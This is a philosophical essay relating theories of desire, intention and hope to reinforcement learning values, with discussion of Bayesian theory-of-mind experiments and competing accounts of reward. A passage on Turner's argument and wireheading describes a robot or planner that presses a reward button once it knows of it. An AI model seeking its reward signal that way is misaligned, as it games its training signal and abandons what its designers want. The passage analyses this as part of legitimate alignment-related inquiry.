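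People also fail to act because they don't care much. In *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain*, a chapter of the *Essay*, Locke uses the word "velleity" for the lowest degree of desire, in which the lack of a thing troubles a man so little that he only faintly wishes for it. A velleity may be for something easy to get. Suppose the effort of walking to the kitchen has a value of −1. Ann values a biscuit at 0.5 and knows there is one in the tin, so the walk is worth −0.5 to her. Ben values a biscuit at 100 but knows the tin is empty, so the walk is worth −1 to him. Neither gets up, although Ben wants a biscuit far more than Ann does.

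Locke also noticed that believing a good to be unattainable can weaken the desire for it, to the extent that the belief eases the discomfort of being without it. But despair, he writes, sometimes brings pain instead of rest. The value equation has no counterpart to this effect, since giving an outcome a probability of zero doesn't change its reward. Aesop's fox calls the grapes sour after failing to reach them. To find out whether he has stopped wanting them or only stopped trying, one would have to put them within his reach.

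### A wish that never moves anyone

People can want things they never try to get. A woman who wants her dead brother back makes no attempt to revive him, but she dreams about him and envies people who have brothers. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get, but she meant the kind of wanting that explains what people do. She held that this kind cannot have just any describable state of affairs as its object, and she set idle wishes and hopes aside. Trying to get something is also a sign of wanting it, not the definition, and wishes have other signs, such as the woman's dreams and envy.

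If desire is a conditional disposition to act, as action-based theorists usually say, her wish can still count as a desire, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Ben, too, would go to the kitchen if he heard that someone had filled the tin.

The spectator is a harder case. Suppose someone offers her a button that would make her favourite athlete win. She may well refuse to press it, though she wants the athlete to win as much as anyone. Presumably she wants a fair win, without her interference, so no action of hers could bring it about, even in principle. People who want a friend to forgive them unprompted are in the same position. A defender of the dispositional view can reasonably point to other things the spectator would do, such as cheering or reporting a rival who cheats. But then the disposition that makes up a desire isn't always a disposition to bring about the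 thing desired.

Others deny that desire needs any link to action. In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground that cannot behave in any way and have no disposition to. They care about the weather, hope for sun and feel disappointed when it rains. If such creatures are possible, desire can consist in how a creature feels and thinks about an outcome. A dispositional theorist can reply that the Weather Watchers would do something about the weather if they had bodies that could act. But such bodies might change what they want, so it is doubtful that what they would do then is evidence of what they want now.

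Pleasure-based theories easily account for all these cases, since the bereaved sister, the spectator and the Weather Watchers would all be delighted to get what they want. But they also imply that a machine without feelings could have no desires, however single-mindedly it pursued something.

### Doubtful intentions and hopes

A person can want something while believing that nothing she does will help bring it about, but philosophers disagree about how much doubt is compatible with an intention. H. P. Grice, in *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), argued that a person who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. He imagines a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by that evening because the police want to question him in the afternoon. His listener feels misled. The man should have said that he hoped to go, or that he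 intended to go if he could.

Donald Davidson answered with a different example in *Intending* (1978). A man writing on a stack of paper interleaved with carbon sheets presses hard to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the tenth will be legible. If it is, he has made ten copies intentionally, and it would be odd to say that he did so without intending to. Davidson could accept that Grice's listener has a right to complain, because people who announce an intention usually let others rely on it. But in his view this is a fact about announcing intentions, and a person can intend to do something without being that confident of doing it.

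The man with the carbons chose how hard to press with the tenth sheet in mind, and he would ease off if he learned that nobody needed more than nine. So it describes his pressing poorly to say, as someone on Grice's side could, that he intends only to press hard and hopes for ten copies. A weaker condition from Anscombe fits both examples better. She held that a man cannot be doing one thing so that another will happen if he admits that the other won't happen if he does it. This rules out cases where he is sure he will fail, but allows those where he merely doubts he will succeed.

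Action values work the same way. If the tenth copy is worth 100 and pressing hard gives it a 5 per cent chance, the copy adds 5 to the value of pressing hard, which may be enough to make that the best option. Any chance above zero counts, however small. This supports Davidson's view about what can guide an action, but guiding an action isn't enough to make something an intention, and Grice's listener wanted to know what he could plan around.

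Hope is often explained as a desire for something together with the belief that it is possible but not certain. Locke called it the pleasure we take in the thought of a probable future enjoyment. The spectator hopes that the athlete will win, since the athlete has some chance. Someone who is sure of dying cannot hope to be immortal but can still wish for it. Hope depends on the probability that the outcome will happen by any route, while intention depends on the probability that it will happen if I act. The athlete might have a 40 per cent chance of winning, and nothing the spectator does can raise it.

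Hope may involve more than desire and probability. In *The Nature of Hope* (2009), Ariel Meirav discusses two convicts in the film *The Shawshank Redemption* who both long for freedom and could agree on how unlikely it is, though one hopes and the other despairs. Meirav suggests that the difference is whether they see what lies outside their control as favourable. If so, an agent could have the same rewards and probabilities as a hopeful person and still lack hope.

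### Desirability as welcome news

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gives a number to the things people wish for, whether or not they can do anything about them. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he attached desirability to propositions, that is, to anything that can be true or false. Roughly, the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. An action is simply a proposition that the agent can make true, such as "I take an umbrella". If w stands for a way the world might turn out and u(w) for how good that would be, then

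desirability of X = Σ P(w | X) × u(w)

where P(w | X) is the probability of w given that X is true.

Suppose a gardener values rain tomorrow at 10 and a dry day at 0, and thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent. Rain has a desirability of 10. She thinks rain dances make no difference, so dancing and staying in her chair each have a desirability of 0.3 × 10 = 3, and she has no reason to dance. The theory still represents her wish for rain at full strength, but a list of her action values would contain only the two 3s.

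Desirability isn't quite the same as desire, however. Suppose her neighbour checks the forecast every evening, and when he leaves an umbrella by the door, it rains nine times out of ten. The news that he has put his umbrella out has a desirability of 9. She would be pleased to hear it because she wants rain and the umbrella is a sign of it, but she doesn't want his umbrella by the door. So something with a high desirability may be what the agent wants or only evidence for it.

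Immortality causes another problem. If someone gives a proposition a probability of zero, the usual definition of P(w | X) requires dividing by zero, which leaves the proposition's desirability undefined. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a billion of living forever can rate it as highly as he likes, but someone certain of dying cannot rate it, although he can surely wish for it. One remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that he can ask what life would be like if he were immortal without assigning immortality a positive probability. A reinforcement learning agent's state values already work like this, since they don't depend on the probability of reaching the state.

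### A room that no path reaches

Suppose the cleaning robot works in a building where one room holds 100 units of dust and has no door. From the corridor, the robot can go left, go right or wait, and none of these leads to any dust. Each action has probability 0 of reaching the room, so the room contributes 0 × 100 to each action value, and all three values are 0. They would also be 0 if the room were clean, or if the reward for entering it were −100.

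A model-based robot that has a floor plan and a dust reading for every room can calculate that it would earn 100 if it started inside the sealed room. If a builder knocks through the wall and the robot adds the opening to its plan, heading that way is immediately worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, with the discount factor used before. Until then, the 100 may have no effect, because a planner that searches forward from the robot's current position never reaches the room and may never look the number up. The number would still guide the robot once its plan included a route, which satisfies the conditional version of the action-based theory about as well as Ben's wish for a biscuit does.

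A model-free robot that has never been in the room has no estimate of it. Its table may contain a 0 for the room, but this is only the number the table started with and doesn't show that the robot has a low opinion of the place. When the builder opens the wall, the robot has no tendency to go in until it happens to explore in that direction. (If the robot uses a neural network instead of a table, the network will give some value for a picture of any room, depending on how much it resembles rooms the robot has cleaned. This is closer to a guess about what the room is worth.)

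The result is different for a model-free robot that used to clean the room before the owner walled up the doorway. Driving to the room was worth 90. If each failed attempt ends the evening with no reward and the learning rate is 0.1, that value falls to 81, then to 72.9, and drops below 1 after 43 failures. The value of cleaning once inside stays at 100, because the robot updates it only when it cleans there. The robot therefore still places a high value on being in the room, but almost none on any action that would take it there. If the wall comes down and the robot wanders in one evening, the value of driving there rises by about 9 before the robot has collected any dust. For a robot that had never been in the room, the first arrival would not change the value of driving there. A model-free agent can thus have something like a wish, but only for something it has obtained before.

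The reward of 100 can hardly express a desire of the robot's if the robot has never been inside the room. If the designer changed the 100 to −100, no number in the robot would differ while the room stayed closed. The robot would come to value the room if it got in, but that doesn't mean it wants the room now, just as a man who would love oysters but has never heard of them doesn't want oysters. The designer may want the room clean, but the reward doesn't show that she does, since she may have written "one unit for each unit of dust" without thinking of this room.

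The model-based robot has a better claim to having a desire of its own. Its 100 also came from the designer, who supplied the rule for turning dust into reward, but where a desire came from doesn't settle whose it is. A child's wish for cake is the child's own, even though evolution gave people a taste for sugar. If anything makes the 100 the robot's own, it is that the robot stores it and would act on it. On a pleasure-based theory of desire, that isn't enough, and only the designer would want anything.

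### The truck that wasn't there

People often attribute desires to others for things that are out of reach. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, tested how people infer such desires. Participants watched short animations of a hungry student on a small campus. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots. In one animation, the student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck nearby, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean truck.

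After each animation, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the hidden spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. For this walk, they rated the Mexican truck, which never appeared on the screen, as his favourite, followed by the Korean and then the Lebanese. They judged that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the hidden spot.

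The student's last action was to eat Korean food, which by then had the highest action value because there was no Mexican truck he could walk to. If people took an agent's desires to be its action values, they should have ranked the Korean truck first. They seem to have judged something closer to his outcome values. But they were asked how much he liked each truck, which concerns a lasting preference, and not whether he still wanted Mexican food while eating Korean.

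Baker and colleagues made 78 animations by varying the student's starting point, his path, the buildings and the number of trucks. They showed them to 17 volunteers from a pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and excluded one man who had misunderstood the instructions. Many participants found the animations that stopped halfway confusing, so the 2011 analysis used only the 54 that ran to the end. The researchers' computer model predicted the average ratings well, with a correlation of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be perfect. A version in which the student always knows where every truck is was much less accurate, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.11.

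*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports almost the same fit, 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, on 73 of the 78 animations. It leaves out the five in which no combination of beliefs and desires made sense of the student's path. Both papers describe the participants identically, including the one man who was excluded, so the figures probably come from the same sixteen people and shouldn't count as a replication. The high figure for desires comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario. Within a type, the model's finer predictions were almost unrelated to the desire ratings. A simple rule based on the direction of the student's movements did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but clearly worse on desires, at 0.62. There is therefore good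 evidence that people consider beliefs and desires together, but weaker evidence that they follow this model in detail.

### Working back from a walk to a wish

The model belongs to an approach that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, had proposed two years before the first food-truck paper. A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. An observer can run this in reverse and ask which beliefs and desires would have led a sensible planner to do what the agent did. In the food-truck model, the desires are the rewards for eating at each truck and the beliefs are probabilities of where the trucks are. The model calculates action values from both and turns them into probabilities of acting with a softmax. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

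P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

A pair of beliefs and desires becomes more probable the better it predicts the walk and the more plausible it was beforehand.

Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the student's total reward, the Korean truck is 5 steps from his office, and 5 steps further on he can see behind the building. From there, the hidden spot and the Korean truck are each 5 steps away. Since he turns back when he sees the Lebanese truck, he must like Korean food better than Lebanese. So he can't have walked past the Korean truck for Lebanese food, and must have been hoping for Mexican.

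The detour makes his walk 10 steps longer whichever truck he ends up at. It pays off only if the Mexican truck is there, so the gain from looking is

p × (m − k) − 10

where p is the chance he gives the Mexican truck and m and k are what Mexican and Korean food are worth to him. Suppose an observer thinks that m − k is either 40 or 10 and p either 0.5 or 0.1, and finds all four combinations equally likely before the walk. With a softmax in which each unit of value counts half, seeing him go and look changes her view as follows.

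| Extra worth of Mexican food | Chance he gives the truck | Gain from looking | Probability that he looks | Observer's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| 40 | 0.1 | −6 | 0.047 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.076 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −9 | 0.011 | 0.01 |

The same few steps have made her 92 per cent sure that he strongly prefers Mexican food and 95 per cent sure that he expected to find it.

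Her confidence depends on the combinations she considered. If Mexican food were worth 200 more to him than Korean and he gave the truck a chance of 0.1, the gain from looking would again be 10, and the walk would fit this combination exactly as well as the one in the top row. Baker and colleagues illustrate the same ambiguity with Harold, who walks across campus to a library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due the next day, he may have come for the night drop box and known all along that the library was closed. An observer can choose among these explanations only by using information besides the walk, such as the time of day or what he is carrying.

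People can also use someone's desires to work out facts they cannot see. In another experiment in the 2017 paper, Baker and colleagues told participants that a person prefers food cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B are sometimes closed. Participants saw only the person's path and had to say which cart stood at each of three places. In one case the person looks north, then goes to look west, and returns north to eat without checking the east. She would have stayed in the north if A had been open there, and she would have had reason to check the east if she had not yet found A. So A is probably in the west and closed, B is in the north and C is in the east. Most participants worked this out, and across 19 paths the model's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the average answers of 176 people. The researchers had recruited new participants online, so this is the stronger of the two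 results.

Baker and colleagues note that people might explain the student's detour by saying that he hoped the Mexican truck would be there, or that he wanted to see which truck was there. The model doesn't give him a separate goal of finding something out, so looking has value only because it may lead to a better lunch. Studies of adults leave open how people develop the ability to infer beliefs and desires together, a question that Richardson, Baker and colleagues took up in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*.

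Later researchers have relaxed the assumption that agents plan well. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled agents that plan only a little way ahead before acting and so can get stuck. An observer using this model can recognise a goal that the agent is failing to reach, whereas one who assumed perfect planning might conclude that the agent had a different goal. Chuanyang Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, applied inverse planning to videos and written descriptions of people looking for things at home. They used a language model to estimate how likely each action would be, given a supposed goal and belief.

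These methods work only if the agent has tried something. The student revealed his taste for Mexican food because he thought he might find it. If he had known that the Mexican truck wasn't coming that day, p would have been 0, the gain from looking would have been −10 however much he loved Mexican food, and he would almost certainly have gone straight to the Korean truck. A student who can't stand Mexican food would have done the same. An observer could tell the two apart only by asking them or by watching their faces when they heard that the truck wasn't coming.

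## A doughnut and its calorie label: is desire the reward, the state value or the action value?

A person wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" on the label and wants it less. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx uses this case in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) to ask what, if anything, the reward of reinforcement learning corresponds to in humans. The person hasn't taken a bite, so the doughnut has produced no new reward. The desire must be something that reading a label can change.

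Suppose Rosa is standing at a bakery counter. The taste of the doughnut would bring a reward of 8. Feeling sick all afternoon would bring −10, and she puts the chance of that at 10 per cent. Without discounting, the state value of having the doughnut is therefore 8 − 1 = 7, and that of walking away is 0. The action value of asking for the doughnut is also 7, because the shop assistant is sure to hand it over. After reading the label, she puts the chance of feeling sick at 40 per cent. The rewards are the same as before, but the state value of having the doughnut and the action value of asking for it have both fallen to 8 − 4 = 4.

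These two values would differ if the cabinet sometimes jammed. Suppose there is no label, but the assistant warns Rosa that the cabinet opens only half the time. Asking is now worth 3.5, even less than after she read the label, while having the doughnut is still worth 7. Rosa would hardly say she wants the doughnut less. Like Ivan's longing for freedom, her desire depends on what the outcome is worth to her and not on her chance of getting it, so here the state value matches her desire better than the action value does.

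State values have drawbacks too. They cover everything the agent expects from a situation, so if a friend is about to repay Rosa 50, being at the counter with the doughnut is worth 57 and being there without it is worth 50. Her desire for the doughnut matches only the difference of 7. Reward shaping can distort even this difference. If a designer gives the state of having the doughnut a potential of 10, Rosa gains an extra 10 when she receives it and loses 10 once she has eaten it. Having it is then worth −3, which is less than walking away, yet she asks for it as readily as before, because asking is worth 10 − 3 = 7. To find a number that fits her desire, we have to add the reward for reaching the outcome to the state value there. That sum is the term in brackets that the value equation multiplies by the probability, and it is the closest thing in the equation to an outcome value.

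### Desire as reward

Rosa wants the taste of the doughnut, and she wants not to feel sick. Reading the label changed neither desire, and it didn't change the rewards. Perhaps reward corresponds to what she wants for its own sake, and she wants the doughnut less only because her beliefs about its effects have changed. Timothy Schroeder defended a view of this kind in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly later developed it together. The three faces are motivation, pleasure and reward. Schroeder holds that reward is what makes a state a desire, while motivation and pleasure are usual effects of desire.

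In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan explains that, on his theory of reward, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. An agent does this if representing the thing as having happened tends to produce a learning signal, which strengthens or weakens the agent's dispositions. In mammals the signal is a release of dopamine, but other kinds of system could produce it differently.

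Tan argues that people can desire something that gives them no pleasure, and can be disposed to do something they have no desire to do. In one experiment, heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get 3.75 milligrams of morphine, although they reported no pleasure from that dose and rated it worthless. They would not do the same for saline. As an example of a disposition without desire, Tan imagines a man who habitually leaves the refrigerator door open when he is hungry, but doesn't want to and is annoyed to find the milk spoiled.

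The morphine result counts against pleasure-based theories, but it doesn't favour Schroeder over someone who identifies desire with motivation, since the addicts showed motivation. The refrigerator is better evidence for him. Tan's main argument is that the learning signal explains both motivation and pleasure, because dopamine reaches the brain areas that control movement and those involved in pleasure. The learning signal should therefore count as the essence of desire, much as atomic structure counts as the essence of gold because it explains gold's appearance and chemical behaviour.

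If desire requires only representation and a learning signal, machines may have desires. Tan considers a program that learns to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart one way or the other. The program has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which predicts the reward. The prediction error is the learning signal. To show that the program also represents things, Tan uses a theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it correlates with that feature and the system uses the correlation to produce some result reliably. The reliability must come from a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback. The program keeps the pole up whichever way it tips because feedback has trained it to. Tan concludes that such programs can plausibly have desires.

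The argument has a gap, because Tan applies Shea's theory in most detail to the prediction error, which represents the difference between two rewards, whereas wanting the pole to be upright would require representing the pole. The gap is easy to fill, since the program's inputs include the pole's angle and it uses them to choose its moves. A more serious problem is that engineers often switch learning off once a program works. The program then produces no learning signals, so on Schroeder's theory it seems to want nothing, although it balances the pole exactly as it did before. A defender of the theory could reply that the balancing is now only a habit. But then the program's desires don't explain what it does after training, when people are most inclined to say that it wants to keep the pole up.

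### The button and the drug

Much of neuroscience takes human rewards to be signals that a few things, such as rich food, sex and bodily harm, trigger from birth. De Font-Reaulx calls this nativism and makes two objections to it. The first is that it is reductionist. If people ultimately pursue only the innate signals, then science and love are only means of getting them. Philosophers have long made the same objection to the theory that people pursue only their own pleasure. The second objection is that if the signal is the goal, the best life consists of wireheading, or pressing a button that produces the signal without the things that normally cause it. People treat such behaviour, for example compulsive scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and they can resist it on reflection.

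Schroeder's theory largely escapes both objections. On his view, a mother wants her children to flourish if representing them as flourishing helps to produce the learning signal. She wants the flourishing, not the signal, so a button that made her falsely believe they were flourishing would not give her what she wants. It remains unclear how representing particular children as flourishing came to produce the signal, since no innate mechanism could have specified those children in advance.

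In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and so shapes a trained agent without necessarily becoming what the agent seeks. Suppose the cleaning robot has a button on its side that would give it 1,000 units of reward. If the robot is model-free and has never pressed the button, that reward has not affected its action values, so it carries on cleaning. Similarly, most people who have never taken heroin don't crave it, however strongly their dopamine neurons would respond to it.

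This shows that an agent need not want whatever would reward it, though some agents may still want reward. A robot that explores may press the button by chance and then press it repeatedly, and a planner that predicts its future rewards and knows about the button will go straight to it. The "reward hypothesis" doesn't settle the matter either. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the conditions that goals must meet to be expressible as maximizing a sum of rewards. A designer who can express her goal this way still has to find out whether the agent she trains shares it.

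### Reward as reaching a goal

Some psychologists avoid reductionism by holding that reward consists in achieving goals that people have acquired, which may be as sophisticated as proving a mathematical conjecture. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield (2019) and to Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins (2023). If Rosa has the goal of eating lightly, she learns from the label that the doughnut would set her back, and its expected reward falls at once, even if she doesn't expect to feel sick.

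This fits the example well, but it doesn't help much in finding out what desire is. If reward is the satisfaction of what a person wants for its own sake, we have to know what she wants before we can say what rewards her. De Font-Reaulx also raises the problem of where the goals come from. Rosa wasn't born with the goal of eating lightly, so presumably she learned it. But learning requires a standard of success, and on this view only a goal can supply one. If she learned to eat lightly because it served an earlier goal of being admired, we can ask where that goal came from too. The regress ends only at a goal she didn't learn, which is the kind of goal nativism started with. He also doubts that a taste for calories and the ambition to prove a theorem play similar enough roles in the mind to be the same kind of thing.

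Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that any agent needs some standard of success to learn better actions, and that it can't learn that standard by the same process. Adding a higher-order reward function to select the agent's reward function doesn't solve the problem, because the higher-order function is then fixed.

But Sripada also explains how new things can become rewarding without a regress. A boy watches the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends. He innately responds to companionship and displays of athletic skill, and the team itself becomes a source of reward signals through a process Sripada calls attachment. The innate basis doesn't change, but what the boy cares about depends on where he grew up. A mother's attachment to her children could arise similarly. Attachment supplies the step missing from Schroeder's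 theory, though Sripada gives only a "first pass" account of it.

### Desire as learned value

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the human brain might behave, treats an agent's desires as something it has learned from reward. He imagines an agent who begins with no desires, and a little demon in her head that sees the reward signal and edits her desires to match it. If she gives a scenario 10 points of desirability and it brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the score. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it adjusts the desirability of whatever she is thinking about when a reward surprises it. Together they tend towards more reward, but the agent herself pursues the things the demon has made desirable, which may or may not include reward itself.

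In reinforcement learning terms, the demon is the learning algorithm and the desires are learned estimates of value. *Reward Function Design* describes the same arrangement in an actor-critic agent, which judges its plans by the learned value function, not by the true reward. The two can diverge in situations unlike those the agent trained in.

On this account, the label changes Rosa's desire without the demon's help. She used to think of the doughnut as a treat and now thinks of it as 600 calories, and her learned scores for the two descriptions differ. The account also predicts that her desire may recover when she stops thinking about the label. Byrnes expects such inconsistencies because the demon edits one thought at a time and never makes the results agree.

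Byrnes uses "desire" for anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when both are possible. He accepts that someone who says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did" must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable overall. This extends the word beyond what a person wants to whatever moves her to act. His agent can still distinguish the two because it scores scenarios as well as plans. If the cabinet were jammed, the thought of eating the doughnut would keep its high score, but the plan of asking for it would score lower than before.

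Sripada's own account of human agency, which he calls valuationism, also separates reward from learned value. De Font-Reaulx summarises it as the claim that minds contain simple, non-conceptual value representations that reflect expected value and steer behaviour. For Sripada, these representations predict the total reward that will follow an action, whereas the reward function captures the agent's aims. So reading the label changes the values that steer Rosa but not her aims. He argues that an agent that gets a reward of 10 for cheese and nothing for grapes may take the grapes by accident or through ignorance, but not knowingly and competently.

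The evidence that people store such values is less settled than this suggests. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, report a long debate about whether the brain explicitly represents action values. Critics often prefer models that adjust the policy directly, but Fox and Loewenstein argue that these models aren't free of values either. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* raises a different doubt. People seem to learn values through several systems, and if these systems respond to different rewards, a person has no single reward function that could represent her aims.

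### Reward as evidence of something else

De Font-Reaulx thinks the difficulties about reward come from giving it two roles. It has to be simple enough for innate signals to deliver, and it also has to be what the agent is ultimately trying to get. His solution, evidentialism, separates these roles. The agent learns from reward signals, but it is trying to get a hidden quantity that he calls basic value, and the signals are evidence of how much of it there is. He compares them to signals from the retina, which change our estimate of how far away a tree is, though the estimate is about the tree and not the retina.

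In his model a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ by action a. The agent can't see θ. After each step it receives an observation o, whose probability depends on θ as well as on what happened, and it updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | everything observed) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × P(θ | everything observed earlier)

It then estimates a state's value by averaging the values the state would have under each possible θ, weighted by these probabilities. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reward signal indicates basic value exactly.

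Suppose the doughnut's basic value is either 9 or 1. After many pleasant mouthfuls, Rosa is 75 per cent sure it is 9, so her estimate is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. If she then reads a label of 600 calories, which she thinks is five times as likely on a food worth 1 as on a food worth 9, her odds in favour of 9 fall from 3:1 to 3:5. Her estimate becomes 0.375 × 9 + 0.625 × 1 = 4.

A greater risk of feeling sick produced the same drop earlier, from 7 to 4, with all the rewards fixed. The doughnut example therefore doesn't favour evidentialism over an ordinary model-based learner. It counts only against accounts on which values never change without new reward, most clearly the pure trial-and-error learner, which would have to eat the doughnut first. (Rats sometimes keep working for food they no longer want, apparently for this reason.) De Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent can learn basic value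 by temporal-difference learning, without Bayes' rule, if the signal is right on average. But that agent learns nothing from a label, and if the signal is systematically wrong, such as by rewarding sugar when basic value lies in healthy eating, it never learns the right values.

A better test would be a change in what someone values that doesn't depend on new predictions. Wentworth and Lorell describe one in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*. The narrator tries a dish called escamoles and likes it. He then learns that it consists of ant larvae, pictures them squirming and feels disgust, which is itself a negative reward signal. (Rosa might feel a similar pang on reading the label, so she may have received a negative reward too.) Next he hears that escamoles are healthy, and he values them more without any reward signal. Finally he reflects that he would feel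 disgust at any insect in his mouth. He partly overrides the disgust because it is weak evidence about the worth of escamoles, just as a wet pavement is poor evidence of rain once you know that the sprinklers were on.

In that last step he seems to learn nothing new about the taste or the effects of escamoles. An agent that simply maximized reward would treat the disgust as negative reward for as long as it lasted. An evidentialist agent can discount it as misleading, and for the same reason it won't press a button that produces reward signals. De Font-Reaulx, commenting online as paul dfr, suggests that an agent unsure whether its signals are accurate would also be wary of irreversible actions, since it might later find that it had been wrong about what was valuable. A defender of the standard view could answer that the narrator is predicting more reward because he expects his disgust to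 fade, but this reply works only if he does expect that.

The main difficulty for evidentialism is to say what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness, and whose actions we can fully explain even if nothing in the world is holy. But for a signal to be misleading, there seems to have to be a fact that it misrepresents. When a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's essay raised a similar doubt, Wentworth compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. We can learn about that apple, and notice when the screen fails, even though no real apple exists. The reader answered that without a real apple, a blue patch on the screen might as well be part of the picture. In the same way, someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill could call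 the feeling an error or conclude that she values singing only when well, and no evidence could decide between these.

The proof that the agent's estimates converge doesn't help here, because it assumes a true θ for them to converge on. De Font-Reaulx partly supplies one in *The Pursuit of Value*. He holds that rational agents represent an option's value, like its weight, as independent of them, and that evolution has plausibly tuned our signals towards what is good for us. There would then be a true value for misleading signals to differ from, but only in creatures with a suitable history. A robot's signals come from its designer, so it is natural to treat them as evidence of what the designer wanted.

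### A forecast that moves the agent

An action value has features of both the detective's list and the shopper's, which raises the following puzzle about direction of fit.

1. A state that ought to change when it fails to match the world has the direction of fit of a belief.
2. An action value forecasts reward, and the agent corrects it when the reward turns out differently.
3. So an action value has the direction of fit of a belief.
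4. A state that moves an agent to change the world has the direction of fit of a desire.
5. An action value moves the agent to act.
6. So an action value has the direction of fit of a desire.
7. No single state has both directions of fit.

Steps 3, 6 and 7 can't all be true. The usual reason for step 7 is that beliefs and desires respond differently to the same news. If Rosa learns that it isn't raining, she should stop believing that it is, but she may go on wanting it to rain. This shows only that no state can be both a belief and a desire about the same thing. Her action value of 7 is a forecast of what asking for the doughnut will bring, and it moves her to ask. A state could do both without contradiction. Philosophers call a state that is both a belief and a desire a "besire", a term that Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, traces to J. E. J. Altham.

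Step 4 is doubtful, however, because Rosa's belief that the bakery is open also helps to move her, and it isn't a desire. An action value also differs from the setting on a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. At a setting of 20 degrees, the thermostat warms a room at 17 and cools one at 23, so the setting works like the shopper's list. A reward of 9 would only make Rosa raise her forecast of 7, whereas if that action value worked like the setting, she would try to prevent a reward of 9 as well as a reward of 5. On their own, Rosa's action values are forecasts, and like the cleaning robot's table, they move her only because she takes the option with the highest one.

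That would settle the matter if all desires worked like the shopper's list, but Peter Carruthers denies this in *Pleasure and Desire*, which summarises part of his 2025 book. He thinks many philosophers confuse felt desires with goals. A felt desire for something is a representation of it with some pleasure built in. When Rosa imagines eating the doughnut, her brain's valuation networks respond to the image with pleasure, and her desire consists of the image and the pleasure together. Carruthers takes pleasure to represent adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the organism in evolutionary terms, so a desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. He argues that only the intention that results from a decision and an automatic urge to move that accompanies felt desires have the opposite direction of fit.

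If he is right, being a forecast doesn't stop an action value from being a desire. But on his account, felt desires attach to imagined outcomes, and the expected value comes from combining those desires with beliefs about how likely the outcomes are. The action value corresponds to this expected value, not to the desire. His distinction also separates two effects the label may have had on Rosa, which people would both describe as wanting the doughnut less and which can't be told apart from a single number. The label may have made the thought of the doughnut less pleasant, or it may have left her craving at full strength and brought in her goal of eating lightly.

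In a model-based agent, it is nearly right to say that an action value is a belief multiplied by a desire. The worth of each outcome includes a state value, which is itself a sum of further probabilities multiplied by further rewards. If we keep expanding it, only probabilities, rewards and discounts are left. The action value is a compound of these, as the fair price of a lottery ticket is a compound of the odds and the prize. A model-free agent reaches roughly the same number by averaging what has happened to it. It never multiplies anything by a probability, so it never has the belief and the desire as separate factors. Hartner argues more generally that the "subjective value" researchers measure in the neuroscience of choice is unlikely to translate accurately into talk of beliefs and desires. His doubt seems justified for the model-free agent, but a model-based agent still keeps its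 probabilities separate from its rewards.

### Values in the way an agent sorts its options

Even in a model-based agent, some of what the agent cares about may lie in neither place. The agent needs a list of states and actions before it can assign values, and this list leaves out most differences. If Rosa sorts breakfasts into sweet and savoury, a doughnut and a bowl of strawberries belong to the same state and have the same value. The calorie label can then change the doughnut's value without changing the strawberries' only if she starts sorting breakfasts differently.

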